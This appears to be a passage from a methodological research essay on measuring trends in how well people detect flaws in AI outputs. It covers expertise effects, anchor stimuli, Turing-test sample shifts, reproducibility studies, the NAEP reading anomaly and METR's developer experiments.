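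Other research can't separate suspicion from skill at all. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that people who called themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate at judging whether a person or a machine had written a news item (a correlation of 0.35). But machines had written about 98% of the items, so anyone who tended to answer "machine" would have scored well, whether or not they could tell the difference.

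### Subject experts and wrong AI advice

These results on origin detection don't apply to flaw detection. Knowing that ChatGPT often uses the word "testament" doesn't help a reader judge whether its claims are true, and Russell and colleagues note that factual accuracy was not an important clue for their readers. To catch an error, a person usually has to know the subject or look things up.

The clearest comparisons of novices and experts come from medicine. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was deliberately wrong half the time. Ten residents were early in their training, and the other ten were more advanced and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.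 The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated real mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

| Experiment | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, choice of next step | Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
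| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, rating of mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advanced residents' advantage looks like skill rather than general distrust of the AI. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in its estimate was 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. The early residents' medians were 4 and 3, so they had noticed something was wrong but often followed the advice anyway. For cancers that the AI rated too low, they chose the right next step only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was correct.

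Oddly, wrong advice hardly affected the advanced residents but lowered very experienced radiologists' accuracy by 37 percentage points, probably because the experiments differed. Dratsch and colleagues gave the radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The residents saw a wrong estimate in about half the cases, always off by at least 33 percentage points, and had to rate their confidence in each estimate, all of which would have put them on guard. They also read written findings, whereas the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. An expert's resistance to AI errors therefore depends heavily on how often and how obviously the AI is wrong.

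Detection also depends on how the AI presents its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. The physicians answered a question, saw a model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

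Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the sources at random, and a physician who was already wavering may have been quicker to see support in them. Even so, a model that gives persuasive citations could lower experts' detection rates without making more mistakes than its predecessor.

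The main lesson for trends from the medical experiments is that expertise can greatly affect detection rates. Across both groups, residents chose correctly in 67% of the cases where the AI estimate was wrong. If a team repeated the experiment with only early residents, the rate would fall to about 45% with the same AI. This 22-point drop is larger than most changes that researchers attribute to a new model.

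#### Programmers

The evidence on code is weaker. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), developers wrote programs with and without help from Google's Gemini. Those with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The predicted success rate was 30% for a developer with average experience and 38% for one whose experience was one standard deviation above average. The experienced developers said they checked Gemini's output against what they knew. Secure code is only an indirect measure of flaw detection, because a developer can also avoid a flaw by writing that part unaided.

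*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared developers who had learned to program before AI tools spread, while they were spreading, or with AI from the start of their careers. A developer's group did not reliably predict how well they handled security. According to *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), some earlier experiments found that expertise helps people who program with AI, some found no difference and some found a disadvantage. The results may be mixed partly because years of programming are a loose measure of the ability that matters. The advanced residents had trained on the task being tested, whereas a developer can work for 20 years without learning much about security.

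#### Experts gain less from outside help

Expertise also affects how much a participant gains by consulting a model. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novice programmers fixed more bugs with a language model, while experienced ones did somewhat better without it. If participants in flaw-detection studies begin to consult models, later studies may therefore find a smaller gap between novices and experts even though neither group has learned anything.

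Language models don't always help novices, though. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices were less accurate with a model than without one at spotting weaknesses in software requirements, the documents that set out what a program must do.

### What using chatbots teaches about their errors

Few researchers have tested whether experience with chatbots, as distinct from subject knowledge, helps people find errors. In the closest test, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 Prolific participants six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and let them look up anything they liked. The chatbot was wrong half the time. When it was wrong, people with greater chatbot literacy gave more correct answers.

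The advantage of participants who know chatbots well could come from skill at noticing errors or at checking. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people visited and found that consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. Participants who know chatbots well may be more likely to ask a second one. Any advantage from doing so would disappear in a study that forbids outside help, if people obeyed the rule.

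Whether participants checked an answer depended more on the person than on the answer. Some verified everything because they believed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never saw a reason to doubt it. The detection rate in such a sample therefore depends partly on how many habitual checkers the researchers happened to recruit.

#### Learning without feedback

People become warier of an AI when they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. But a bad diagram is easy to recognise, while many errors in answers and code are not, and users can't learn from errors they miss.

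In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the opening conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Those who didn't get this feedback followed the helpful chatbot 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, so they had not learned to distrust the unhelpful one.

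A regular user has far more than five conversations in a week, and over years of use may discover enough errors by chance to make up for the missing feedback. Programmers get some feedback because faulty code eventually breaks, so if experience alone made people careful, we should see that effect in programmers.

Experience with chatbots and expertise mostly don't change detection. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 users of AI coding tools, 99.1% of whom had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Yet only 25% said they read every line before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. Those who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53), but all of these data are self-reported, and careless readers may not remember every bug. *From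 Prompting to Verification* (2026) cites several studies in which developers at every level of experience knew the risks of AI-generated code but did not consistently check it more.

#### Complacency

Access to a chatbot can make people stop thinking for themselves, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their three experiments, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer and could consult an AI. Their scores improved when the AI's advice was correct, but fell below those of people without AI when it was wrong. Consulting the AI made them more confident even when its advice was wrong.

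These experiments measure the effect of having access to an AI in a single session, not the effect of years of use. A lasting effect would require people to lose a skill or never acquire it. In the study of software requirements, novices who began the task with a language model learned less from it than those who began without one, which is slight evidence that AI use can keep people from acquiring a skill. Nobody has followed users long enough to know whether such differences last. If they do, a pool of people who trained with AI tools would catch fewer flaws on their own than the same kind of people did in 2022.

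Complacency also seems fairly easy to reduce. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. Researchers could therefore mistake the effect of a change in a study's instructions for an effect of growing experience.

### Samples that gain familiarity and lose expertise

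People with more expertise often use chatbots less. *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals*, a survey of 482 surgical staff and students, reports average ChatGPT literacy scores of 29.8 for medical students, 29.2 for residents and 26.5 for consultants. A team that replaces senior participants with students therefore gets people who know chatbots better and medicine less well. The loss of expertise probably affects flaw detection more than the gain in chatbot knowledge does, given how far wrong advice misled the early residents. A researcher who recorded only chatbot use might then conclude that experience with AI makes people worse at catching its errors.

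Splitting participants by chatbot use will also become less practical as non-users disappear. *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on how easily developers could maintain code that others had written with AI, compared developers who used AI assistants with those who did not. The paper predicted that non-users would become hard to find and that the experiment might be one of the last chances to study them.

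## Showing the same outputs to new participants

Few studies record enough about their participants for anyone to work out later how much a change in the pool affected the results. A team can measure that effect directly by showing new participants anchor stimuli, which are old outputs that earlier participants also judged.

The team mixes the anchors with newer models' outputs on the same questions, removes dates and other clues to the outputs' age, and shows everything in random order to one sample of current participants. This gives a fair comparison of the models for today's participants, and the anchors link the results to the earlier study.

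### Linking a new study to an old one

Suppose participants in 2022 caught 60% of the flaws in an old model's answers. A sample in 2026 catches 45% of the flaws in a new model's answers and 70% of the flaws in the old answers. The team subtracts the shift on the anchors from the total change, in log-odds:

*corrected change = (new outputs today − old outputs then) − (anchors today − anchors then)*

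In log-odds, the total change is −0.20 − 0.41 = −0.61. The anchors rose by 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, so the corrected change is −0.61 − 0.44 = −1.05. Adding this to the 2022 value of 0.41 gives −0.64. Participants like those of 2022 would therefore have caught about 34% of the new flaws, whereas the published rates fell from 60% to only 45%.

If the anchors are all the old outputs, the 2022 results cancel out of the formula, and the corrected change is the gap in detection rates between old and new outputs in the 2026 sample. The team then needs the 2022 results only to show how much the participants changed and to express the new results on the old study's scale. If the team reuses only some of the old outputs, the 2022 results stay in the formula, and the correction depends on whether those outputs are typical of the rest.

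The formula assumes that a change of participants moves every item by the same amount in log-odds. Even when that is true, the shift in the average detection rate depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Suppose new participants score 1 higher in log-odds on every item. If earlier participants caught each item 50% of the time, the average rises to 73%. If they caught half the items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average also starts at 50% but rises only to 60%, which looks like a shift of 0.39 in log-odds. A team can avoid this error by comparing results item by item, or by choosing anchors that vary in difficulty about as much as the new outputs do.

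The anchors should also include outputs without flaws. Otherwise, the team can't link the false alarm rates of earlier and new participants, and if new participants are just more suspicious, they will seem better at detecting flaws.

### A test with students and Prolific workers

Checking the assumption of equal shifts requires two groups who judged several of the same systems. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, provide such data for origin detection. They ran nearly the same experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 Prolific workers. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Some of the language models had only a minimal prompt, while others had a "persona" prompt that told them to write like an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture.

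The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. The detection rate is 100% minus this share. Because interrogators had to pick exactly one partner, a general suspicion of machines could not affect the detection rate.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Shift in log-odds | Standard error | Student rate predicted from the Prolific rate and ELIZA's shift |
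|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 64.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 0.79 | 0.26 | 52.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 0.91 | 0.39 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 30.2% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 0.52 | 0.42 | used as the anchor |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 16.8% |

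All six systems fooled Prolific workers more often than students. Using ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as the anchor, we can subtract its shift of 0.52 from the Prolific result for LLaMA with a persona. This predicts that students would pick LLaMA 52% of the time. They picked it 45% of the time, so ELIZA's shift accounts for about two thirds of the 19-point gap between the samples. Across the five language-model systems, the correction reduces the average error from 14 points to 4.

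Luck probably helped, because ELIZA's shift is very uncertain. Prolific workers picked ELIZA in 20 games and the human in 53, and students picked ELIZA in 11 and the human in 49, so the standard error of the shift is √(1/20 + 1/53 + 1/11 + 1/49) = 0.42. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 1.35. At those extremes, the prediction for LLaMA would be 72% or 32%, so we can't tell from this anchor alone whether the correction should go up or down.

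Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 18 times as many games, or roughly 1,200 with ELIZA in each sample. The later team can't achieve this alone, because the 60 student games would keep the standard error above 0.33 even with unlimited Prolific games. Researchers who want others to be able to link to their results therefore need to collect many judgements of the future anchors in the original study.

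Using several anchors helps. The other five systems have an average shift of 0.55, weighted by precision, with a standard error of 0.16. This narrows the prediction for LLaMA to between 43% and 59%. (These calculations treat games as independent, although each interrogator played several.)

The shifts in the table range from 0.32 to 0.91. If the true shift were the same for all six systems, chance would produce differences at least this large about four times in five. The data are therefore consistent with the assumption of an equal shift, but also with a true difference of a full unit between some of the systems. The test was also an easy one because both groups played at about the same time, so no anchor had years to become outdated.

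The shifts don't prove that Prolific workers are worse judges, because each sample also supplied the human partners who competed against the machine in every game. If Prolific workers seem less human in a chat than students do, all six machines would benefit, perhaps by similar amounts. The prompts also differed slightly. The student version included the current class schedule, and the Prolific version included the payment. Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better because they could ask about things fellow students would know, such as campus lunch spots.

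Whatever the cause, the result matters for the Turing tests behind the International AI Safety Report's 77%, because the participants changed from Prolific workers to undergraduates when the model changed. The average shift across the six systems in the table is 0.62. If students had the same advantage in those tests, Prolific workers would have judged GPT-4o to be human about 86% of the time, so the change of participants would have hidden part of the difference between the models. This is a rough estimate, because interrogators in those tests had one partner and no human to compare it with.

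### ELIZA from 2023 to 2025

Jones and Bergen have used ELIZA in three tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used interrogators who were recruited through social media and could play as often as they liked on a public website. In the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen paid Prolific workers to play once. Interrogators in both tests had a single partner and said whether it was human. In the 2025 test, they chose between two partners, so d′ is √2 × z(accuracy).

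| Test | Format | ELIZA judged human | Real people judged human | d′ for ELIZA against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, website visitors | One partner | 22% | 66% | 1.18 |
| 2024, Prolific workers | One partner | 22% | 67% | 1.21 |
| 2025, students | Choice of two | 18% | Does not apply | 1.28 |
| 2025, Prolific workers | Choice of two | 27% | Does not apply | 0.85 |

The drop on Prolific from 1.21 to 0.85 could easily be chance. ELIZA's rate didn't change between 2023 and 2024, so under the linking formula, every other change between those studies would count as a change in the language models. That seems reasonable for GPT-4, which went from 50% with its best prompt to 54% with a slightly modified version. But GPT-3.5 rose from 14% with that prompt to 50%. The 14% comes from only 28 games, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The 2024 test used a January 2024 version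 of GPT-3.5, probably newer than the one most website visitors met.

An anchor therefore has to keep the same prompt and format as well as the same model. Undergraduates took GPT-4o for human 77% of the time in one test and 17% of the time in another, with a different prompt and format. In flaw detection, a team can store the old answers and show them again word for word. It can't do this with live conversations, because the machine has to respond to each new person. Running the old model again may not be possible either, because companies withdraw old models. ELIZA is useful as an anchor partly because anyone can still run it.

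#### Practice that moved two systems in opposite directions

On the public website, interrogators became more accurate as they played more games, but they seem to have improved only against some of the machines. In their first games, they judged ELIZA human 15% of the time, and the published totals imply about 24% in later games. For GPT-4 with the "November" prompt, the rate fell from 43% to about 28%. If ELIZA had been the anchor, practised interrogators would have seemed worse at spotting machines, even though they had become better at spotting GPT-4 with the "November" prompt.

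This evidence is weak. Only 39 of the first games involved ELIZA, people who keep playing may differ from those who stop, and comparing a dozen prompts will turn up some contrasts by chance. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. In the 2025 test, some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. As people get used to polite assistants, a crude old program may start to seem less like a machine. ELIZA's rate could then rise even while people get better at recognising modern chatbots.

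#### Real people as anchors

The human partners serve as a reference for the false alarm rate, which is how often participants mistake a human for an AI. In 2024, participants judged human partners to be human only 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen attributed this to people's rising expectations of AI, but the figure had been 66% a year earlier. The two studies alone don't show that suspicion rose, though it may have risen before 2023, or the change from curious website visitors to paid workers may have hidden a rise.

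### Texts that new raters judged again

For flaw detection, the best repeats come from ReproNLP, a series of projects in which laboratories rerun published human evaluations of text-generating systems with the same outputs and new raters. One of the original studies, from 2022, asked two raters whether computer-written definitions of scientific terms contained factual errors, and let them look things up online. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated this in *ReproHum #0033-05* with two new raters, who each made 300 judgements.

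*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares the results and adds a check in which language models did the same task. The table shows the share of definitions that both raters marked as wrong. These shares are not detection rates, because neither study independently established which definitions contained errors.

| System that wrote the definitions | Original raters | New raters | Shift in log-odds | Language models |
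|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | +1.94 | 25% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | +0.75 | 35% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | −0.55 | 85% |

If a researcher had used the SVM definitions as an anchor to correct the new raters' figure for DExperts, the correction would have made it much less accurate. The figure would have fallen from 54% to 14%. The original raters had marked 67%, so the error would have grown from 13 points to 53.

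Each study had only two raters, so the results depend heavily on who they were, and the difference may not reflect a general change in the pool between 2022 and 2025. A later team can reduce the influence of individual raters in its own study by recruiting more people, but it can't do this for the old one. Belz and colleagues think the original result is probably closer to the truth, because the language models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters did.

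The pattern of shifts varied in other repeats. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) had new raters score the fluency of definitions from the same three systems. All three scores fell by similar amounts, between 0.5 and 0.8 points on a four-point scale, so an anchor would have worked fairly well. In another laboratory's repeat of the same task, the scores of two systems fell by about 0.6 points and the third barely fell.

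*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes a repeated evaluation in which an anchor could have hidden drift completely. Raters scored meeting summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness. One of the new groups gave the reference summaries 4.6, almost the same as the original 4.7, but scored the six automatic systems 0.8 to 1.5 points lower than before. Someone using the reference summaries as anchors would have concluded that the raters had not changed and that the systems had become worse, although the summaries were the same.

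#### Comparisons and counts of errors

The most repeatable results came from raters who compared outputs directly. In one experiment, raters chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original text. The top system scored 58 on a scale from −100 to 100 in the original study and 57 in both repeats, and all the systems kept their ranks. The scores were stable partly because raters have to prefer one of the two outputs however strict they are, so a general increase in strictness can't affect the score. Such comparisons are a good way to rank models despite drift, but they don't give a detection rate.

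Counts of errors were much less repeatable, even in an evaluation with more than 130 participants per study. Participants counted the facts in a text that its source supported and the facts that the source contradicted. Belz and colleagues measure disagreement between studies with a statistic on which values up to about 10 are good and values above about 30 are poor. The counts of supported facts scored 12, and the counts of contradicted facts scored 85. Part of this gap may arise because, if contradictions were rare, small differences between the counts would be large in relative terms.

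### The same videos on two platforms

People who rate video quality have to notice defects, as participants in flaw-detection studies do, although they aren't looking for AI errors. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) damaged clips of people talking, for example by blurring them or freezing frames. Participants rated each damaged clip against the original on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers ran the test five times on Mechanical Turk and five times on Prolific, with a separate group of people each time.

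Within each platform, the average ratings for the different types and levels of damage correlated at 0.99 between groups. Across the two platforms, the correlation was 0.96. These figures suggest that the order of the ratings was stable, but they can't rule out drift, because the correlation would have been the same if every participant on one platform had rated every clip a full point lower.

Ratings also shifted more for some clips than for others. Prolific workers rated clips with frozen frames significantly lower than Mechanical Turk workers did, and Naderi and Cutler leave the reason open. Remote access probably doesn't explain the difference, since they had screened out Mechanical Turk workers who used a remote desktop, which shows the screen of another computer.

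In their earlier test on Mechanical Turk, the ratings of remote-desktop users differed significantly from those of other workers at six of the seven levels of blurring, but at only one of the ten levels of JPEG compression. If the share of remote users had grown between two studies, ratings of compressed anchor clips would have changed little, even as ratings of blurred clips changed a lot. By analogy, a team that plans to show participants subtle reasoning errors shouldn't rely on anchors with arithmetic slips.

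### The reading scores of 1986

In a classic case, reused questions gave a false trend in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests new samples of US students every few years. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues reported in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (1988) that reading scores seemed to fall substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds between 1984 and 1986, while rising slightly among 13-year-olds.

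*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts attributed the drop to changes in the test. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. The panel also suspected that the mix of students had changed. Stricter graduation rules may have led more weak students to drop out before the 1984 test, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained. One panel member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics.

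When NAEP tested students again in 1988, scores were back at their 1984 level (Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). That makes a real decline less likely, since national reading ability would have had to fall and recover within four years. The later analysis found that the drop probably arose because students met the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) also names changes in question order and context as a partial cause. NAEP's analysts concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," though they admitted that they did not fully understand the results.

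A detection study that mixes old and new outputs changes the conditions under which participants judge the old ones. A clumsy sentence may not have bothered participants in 2022 if they saw only the old model's answers, but it may look suspicious next to polished answers from 2026. Randomizing the order keeps the comparison between models fair within the new sample, but it doesn't restore the 2022 conditions, so the link between the two studies becomes doubtful.

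A team can measure this effect by dividing its participants at random. One group sees only the old outputs, with the original instructions and order, and the other sees the mixture. Any difference between the groups on the old outputs shows the effect of context, and the first group's results can be compared with those from 2022. NAEP used a similar safeguard when it updated its long-running trend test in 2004. It ran the old and new procedures in parallel, and the results differed by only a few points, according to Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016).

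### Anchors that leak or grow old

Participants can learn the answers to test items that stay in use. On Mechanical Turk, Naderi and Cutler used control clips with known answers to catch careless workers, then invited 26 workers with suspicious ratings to take a new test. Fifteen passed even when the researchers swapped or renamed the clips. They failed only when the better video no longer had the larger file, so they had apparently been getting the answers from the files without judging the pictures.

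These workers had a large effect on the results. Participants rated lightly compressed videos −1.9 on average with the old control clips, although the compression should have been invisible, and −0.1 with new control clips that removed the clue. A detection study could have the same problem if, for example, all the flawed anchors came from one file folder or had the same length.

Language models may also have read published outputs and the correct answers during training. After its first mathematics test in 1972–73, NAEP published about half the questions and kept the rest secret so that it could reuse them five years later. AI researchers often publish all their data so that others can check their work. They could instead publish most of the items for checking and keep the rest secret for later studies.

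Keeping an item secret doesn't stop it from becoming outdated. Haertel notes that NAEP's early objectives included calculating with a slide rule and using library card catalogues. A student today might fail such questions without being worse at mathematics or reading than a student in 1972. In flaw detection, even the correct answer can change. A model's statement about who leads a country may be right in 2022 and wrong in 2026. A participant who flags it in 2026 would lower the team's score unless the team updates its answer key or tells participants which date to assume.

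People also learn to recognise patterns in old models' writing. The skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment would do well on anchor outputs from 2024, but their scores would be weak evidence of how well they would recognise text from a model without those patterns.

Participants who consult a current language model have a similar advantage on old outputs. When Belz and colleagues gave the old scientific definitions to language models, at least one model reported an error in 98% of the definitions generated by DExperts, while the original human raters reported errors in 86%. Some of these reports may have been false alarms, but a participant who asked a chatbot would probably flag more of the old definitions than the original raters did.

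Learned habits, leaks and AI help tend to raise detection on old items more than on new ones. This makes the participants' improvement on the anchors look larger than their improvement overall, so the correction makes the new model's errors seem harder to find than they are. Anchored trends are therefore more likely to overstate a decline in detection than to understate it. ELIZA may be an exception if people find it less machine-like than they used to.

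Teams can limit how much anchors age by linking each study to the previous one instead of always linking back to 2022. NAEP's analysts recommended that new questions count towards long-term trends only after students had answered them in two consecutive assessments. In a detection series, teams could use one round's new outputs as anchors in the next round and then drop them.

Each link in the chain adds its own error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.2, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.4, almost as large as that of the ELIZA shift. A team can check the chain by keeping a few of the oldest anchors in every round, which provides a direct link to 2022. If the direct link and the chain disagree by more than chance would explain, drift has not moved all the items equally, and the team should report both results without averaging them.

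## Keeping the same participants from study to study

A team can also have the same panel judge the current models' outputs in each round, instead of reusing the same outputs. Russell and colleagues did this on a small scale, keeping the same five readers while the AI articles changed. As long as everyone returns, the composition part of Kitagawa's formula is zero.

Other influences remain. Participants go on learning between rounds. Taking part can itself change how they respond later, which survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. Some people also drop out (*attrition*), which changes the mix after all if they differ from those who stay. The change that a panel records is therefore a sum:

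*observed change = effect of the newer outputs + learning outside the study + conditioning + effect of dropout*

Learning outside the study is a bias only for some research questions. Researchers should leave its effect in when they ask whether people are keeping up with the models, since this learning is part of how people keep up. They have to remove it to find out whether newer errors are harder to see, and for that the panel would also need anchor stimuli.

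Dropout can create a trend even when nobody's detection rate changes. Suppose half of a 100-person panel catches 70% of flaws and the other half catches 50%, for an average of 60%. If 10 of the better half and 30 of the weaker half leave, the remaining 60 people catch an average of 63%. Researchers can avoid this by comparing those 60 people only with their own earlier results, but the trend then describes only the kind of person who stays in panels.

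### How stable individual workers were before chatbots

A panel is most useful if people's skill stays about the same unless something important happens to them. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found this kind of stability in about nine million image annotations by workers on Mechanical Turk. Some workers described parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The researchers scored each worker against the majority verdict of several workers. They concentrated on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

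| Task | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

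Checking is the task closest to flaw detection, but agreement with the majority is an insensitive measure of how well checkers detect errors. Judging by the regular writers' accuracy, only about 12% of the questions and answers were wrong. If the checkers' detection rate had fallen by 10 percentage points, their overall agreement would have fallen by little more than 1 point, so the number of errors they caught could have changed considerably with little effect on the figures in the table.

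The stable workers were also fewer than 5% of the checkers. Hata and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,134 workers that suggests how such a minority forms. They varied how accurate a worker had to be for them to accept the work. Workers above the threshold carried on at their usual quality, while those below it did not improve and many stopped doing the tasks. The group's average can therefore rise because weaker workers leave, even when individual workers are very stable.

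The longest of the three datasets covered nine months, whereas a series of detection studies has to span years. Mechanical Turk has also closed since 2016. Most importantly, a worker's performance can now change overnight if they open a chatbot, as most of the regular ChatGPT users studied by Sehgal and colleagues had done at least once. The old result might still help to spot such a change, since a sudden improvement would stand out in a steady record. But each person would have to judge many items, because with 20 flawed outputs in each round, chance alone typically moves an individual's detection rate by about 15 points.

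### METR's experiments with programmers

The research organisation METR had several of these problems when it repeated an experiment with some of the same people. The experiment measured how much time AI saves programmers, but the same problems apply to detection studies.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which 16 developers listed real tasks from software projects they already worked on. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers compared the average times the developers reported with and without AI, adjusting for how long the developers had expected the tasks to take. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

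METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the two groups separately:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

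The measured effect of AI changed by 37 percentage points among returning developers, but by only 23 when the follow-up group was new recruits, as it is in most published comparisons of detection rates. The gap between the two groups in the follow-up could easily be due to chance, and the interval for the ten returning developers is about twice as wide as the one for the 47 new recruits.

Even the 37-point difference does not compare exactly the same people, because the 19% is an average over all 16 developers, and only ten of them took part in the follow-up. METR has published both datasets, so a researcher could compare those ten with their own earlier results. That comparison still could not separate the effect of better tools from the effect of the developers' growing practice with them. Many developers had moved from chat assistants to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry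 out longer pieces of work on their own.

#### Why METR distrusts its own follow-up

METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds developers up, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

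All of this probably removed people and tasks for which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people another reason to refuse. METR believes, based on interviews and surveys, that rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut, but the two changes happened at the same time, so METR can't use the data to separate their effects.

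It is hard to say how much the missing work matters. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% for the whole follow-up sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the highest gainers, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Half is probably too high, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% refers to developers who withheld *some* tasks. But the speed-up could also be more than 20%, because a task that takes a tenth of the time with AI would have a far larger speed-up than any TFD estimated.

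*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects in medical and economic trials do, repeats of the 2025 experiment could give anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. The range is wide partly because trials usually differ in their participants. Bringing ten developers back should remove some of that variation, but their tasks and pay still changed.

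#### The same problem in a detection panel

A team that measures how well people detect flaws unaided has to ask them to work without AI, as METR did. In 2022 participants gave up nothing by agreeing. Now a programmer who normally has a model review every change may find it tedious to read code alone, and may decline, quit halfway or quietly use the model anyway.

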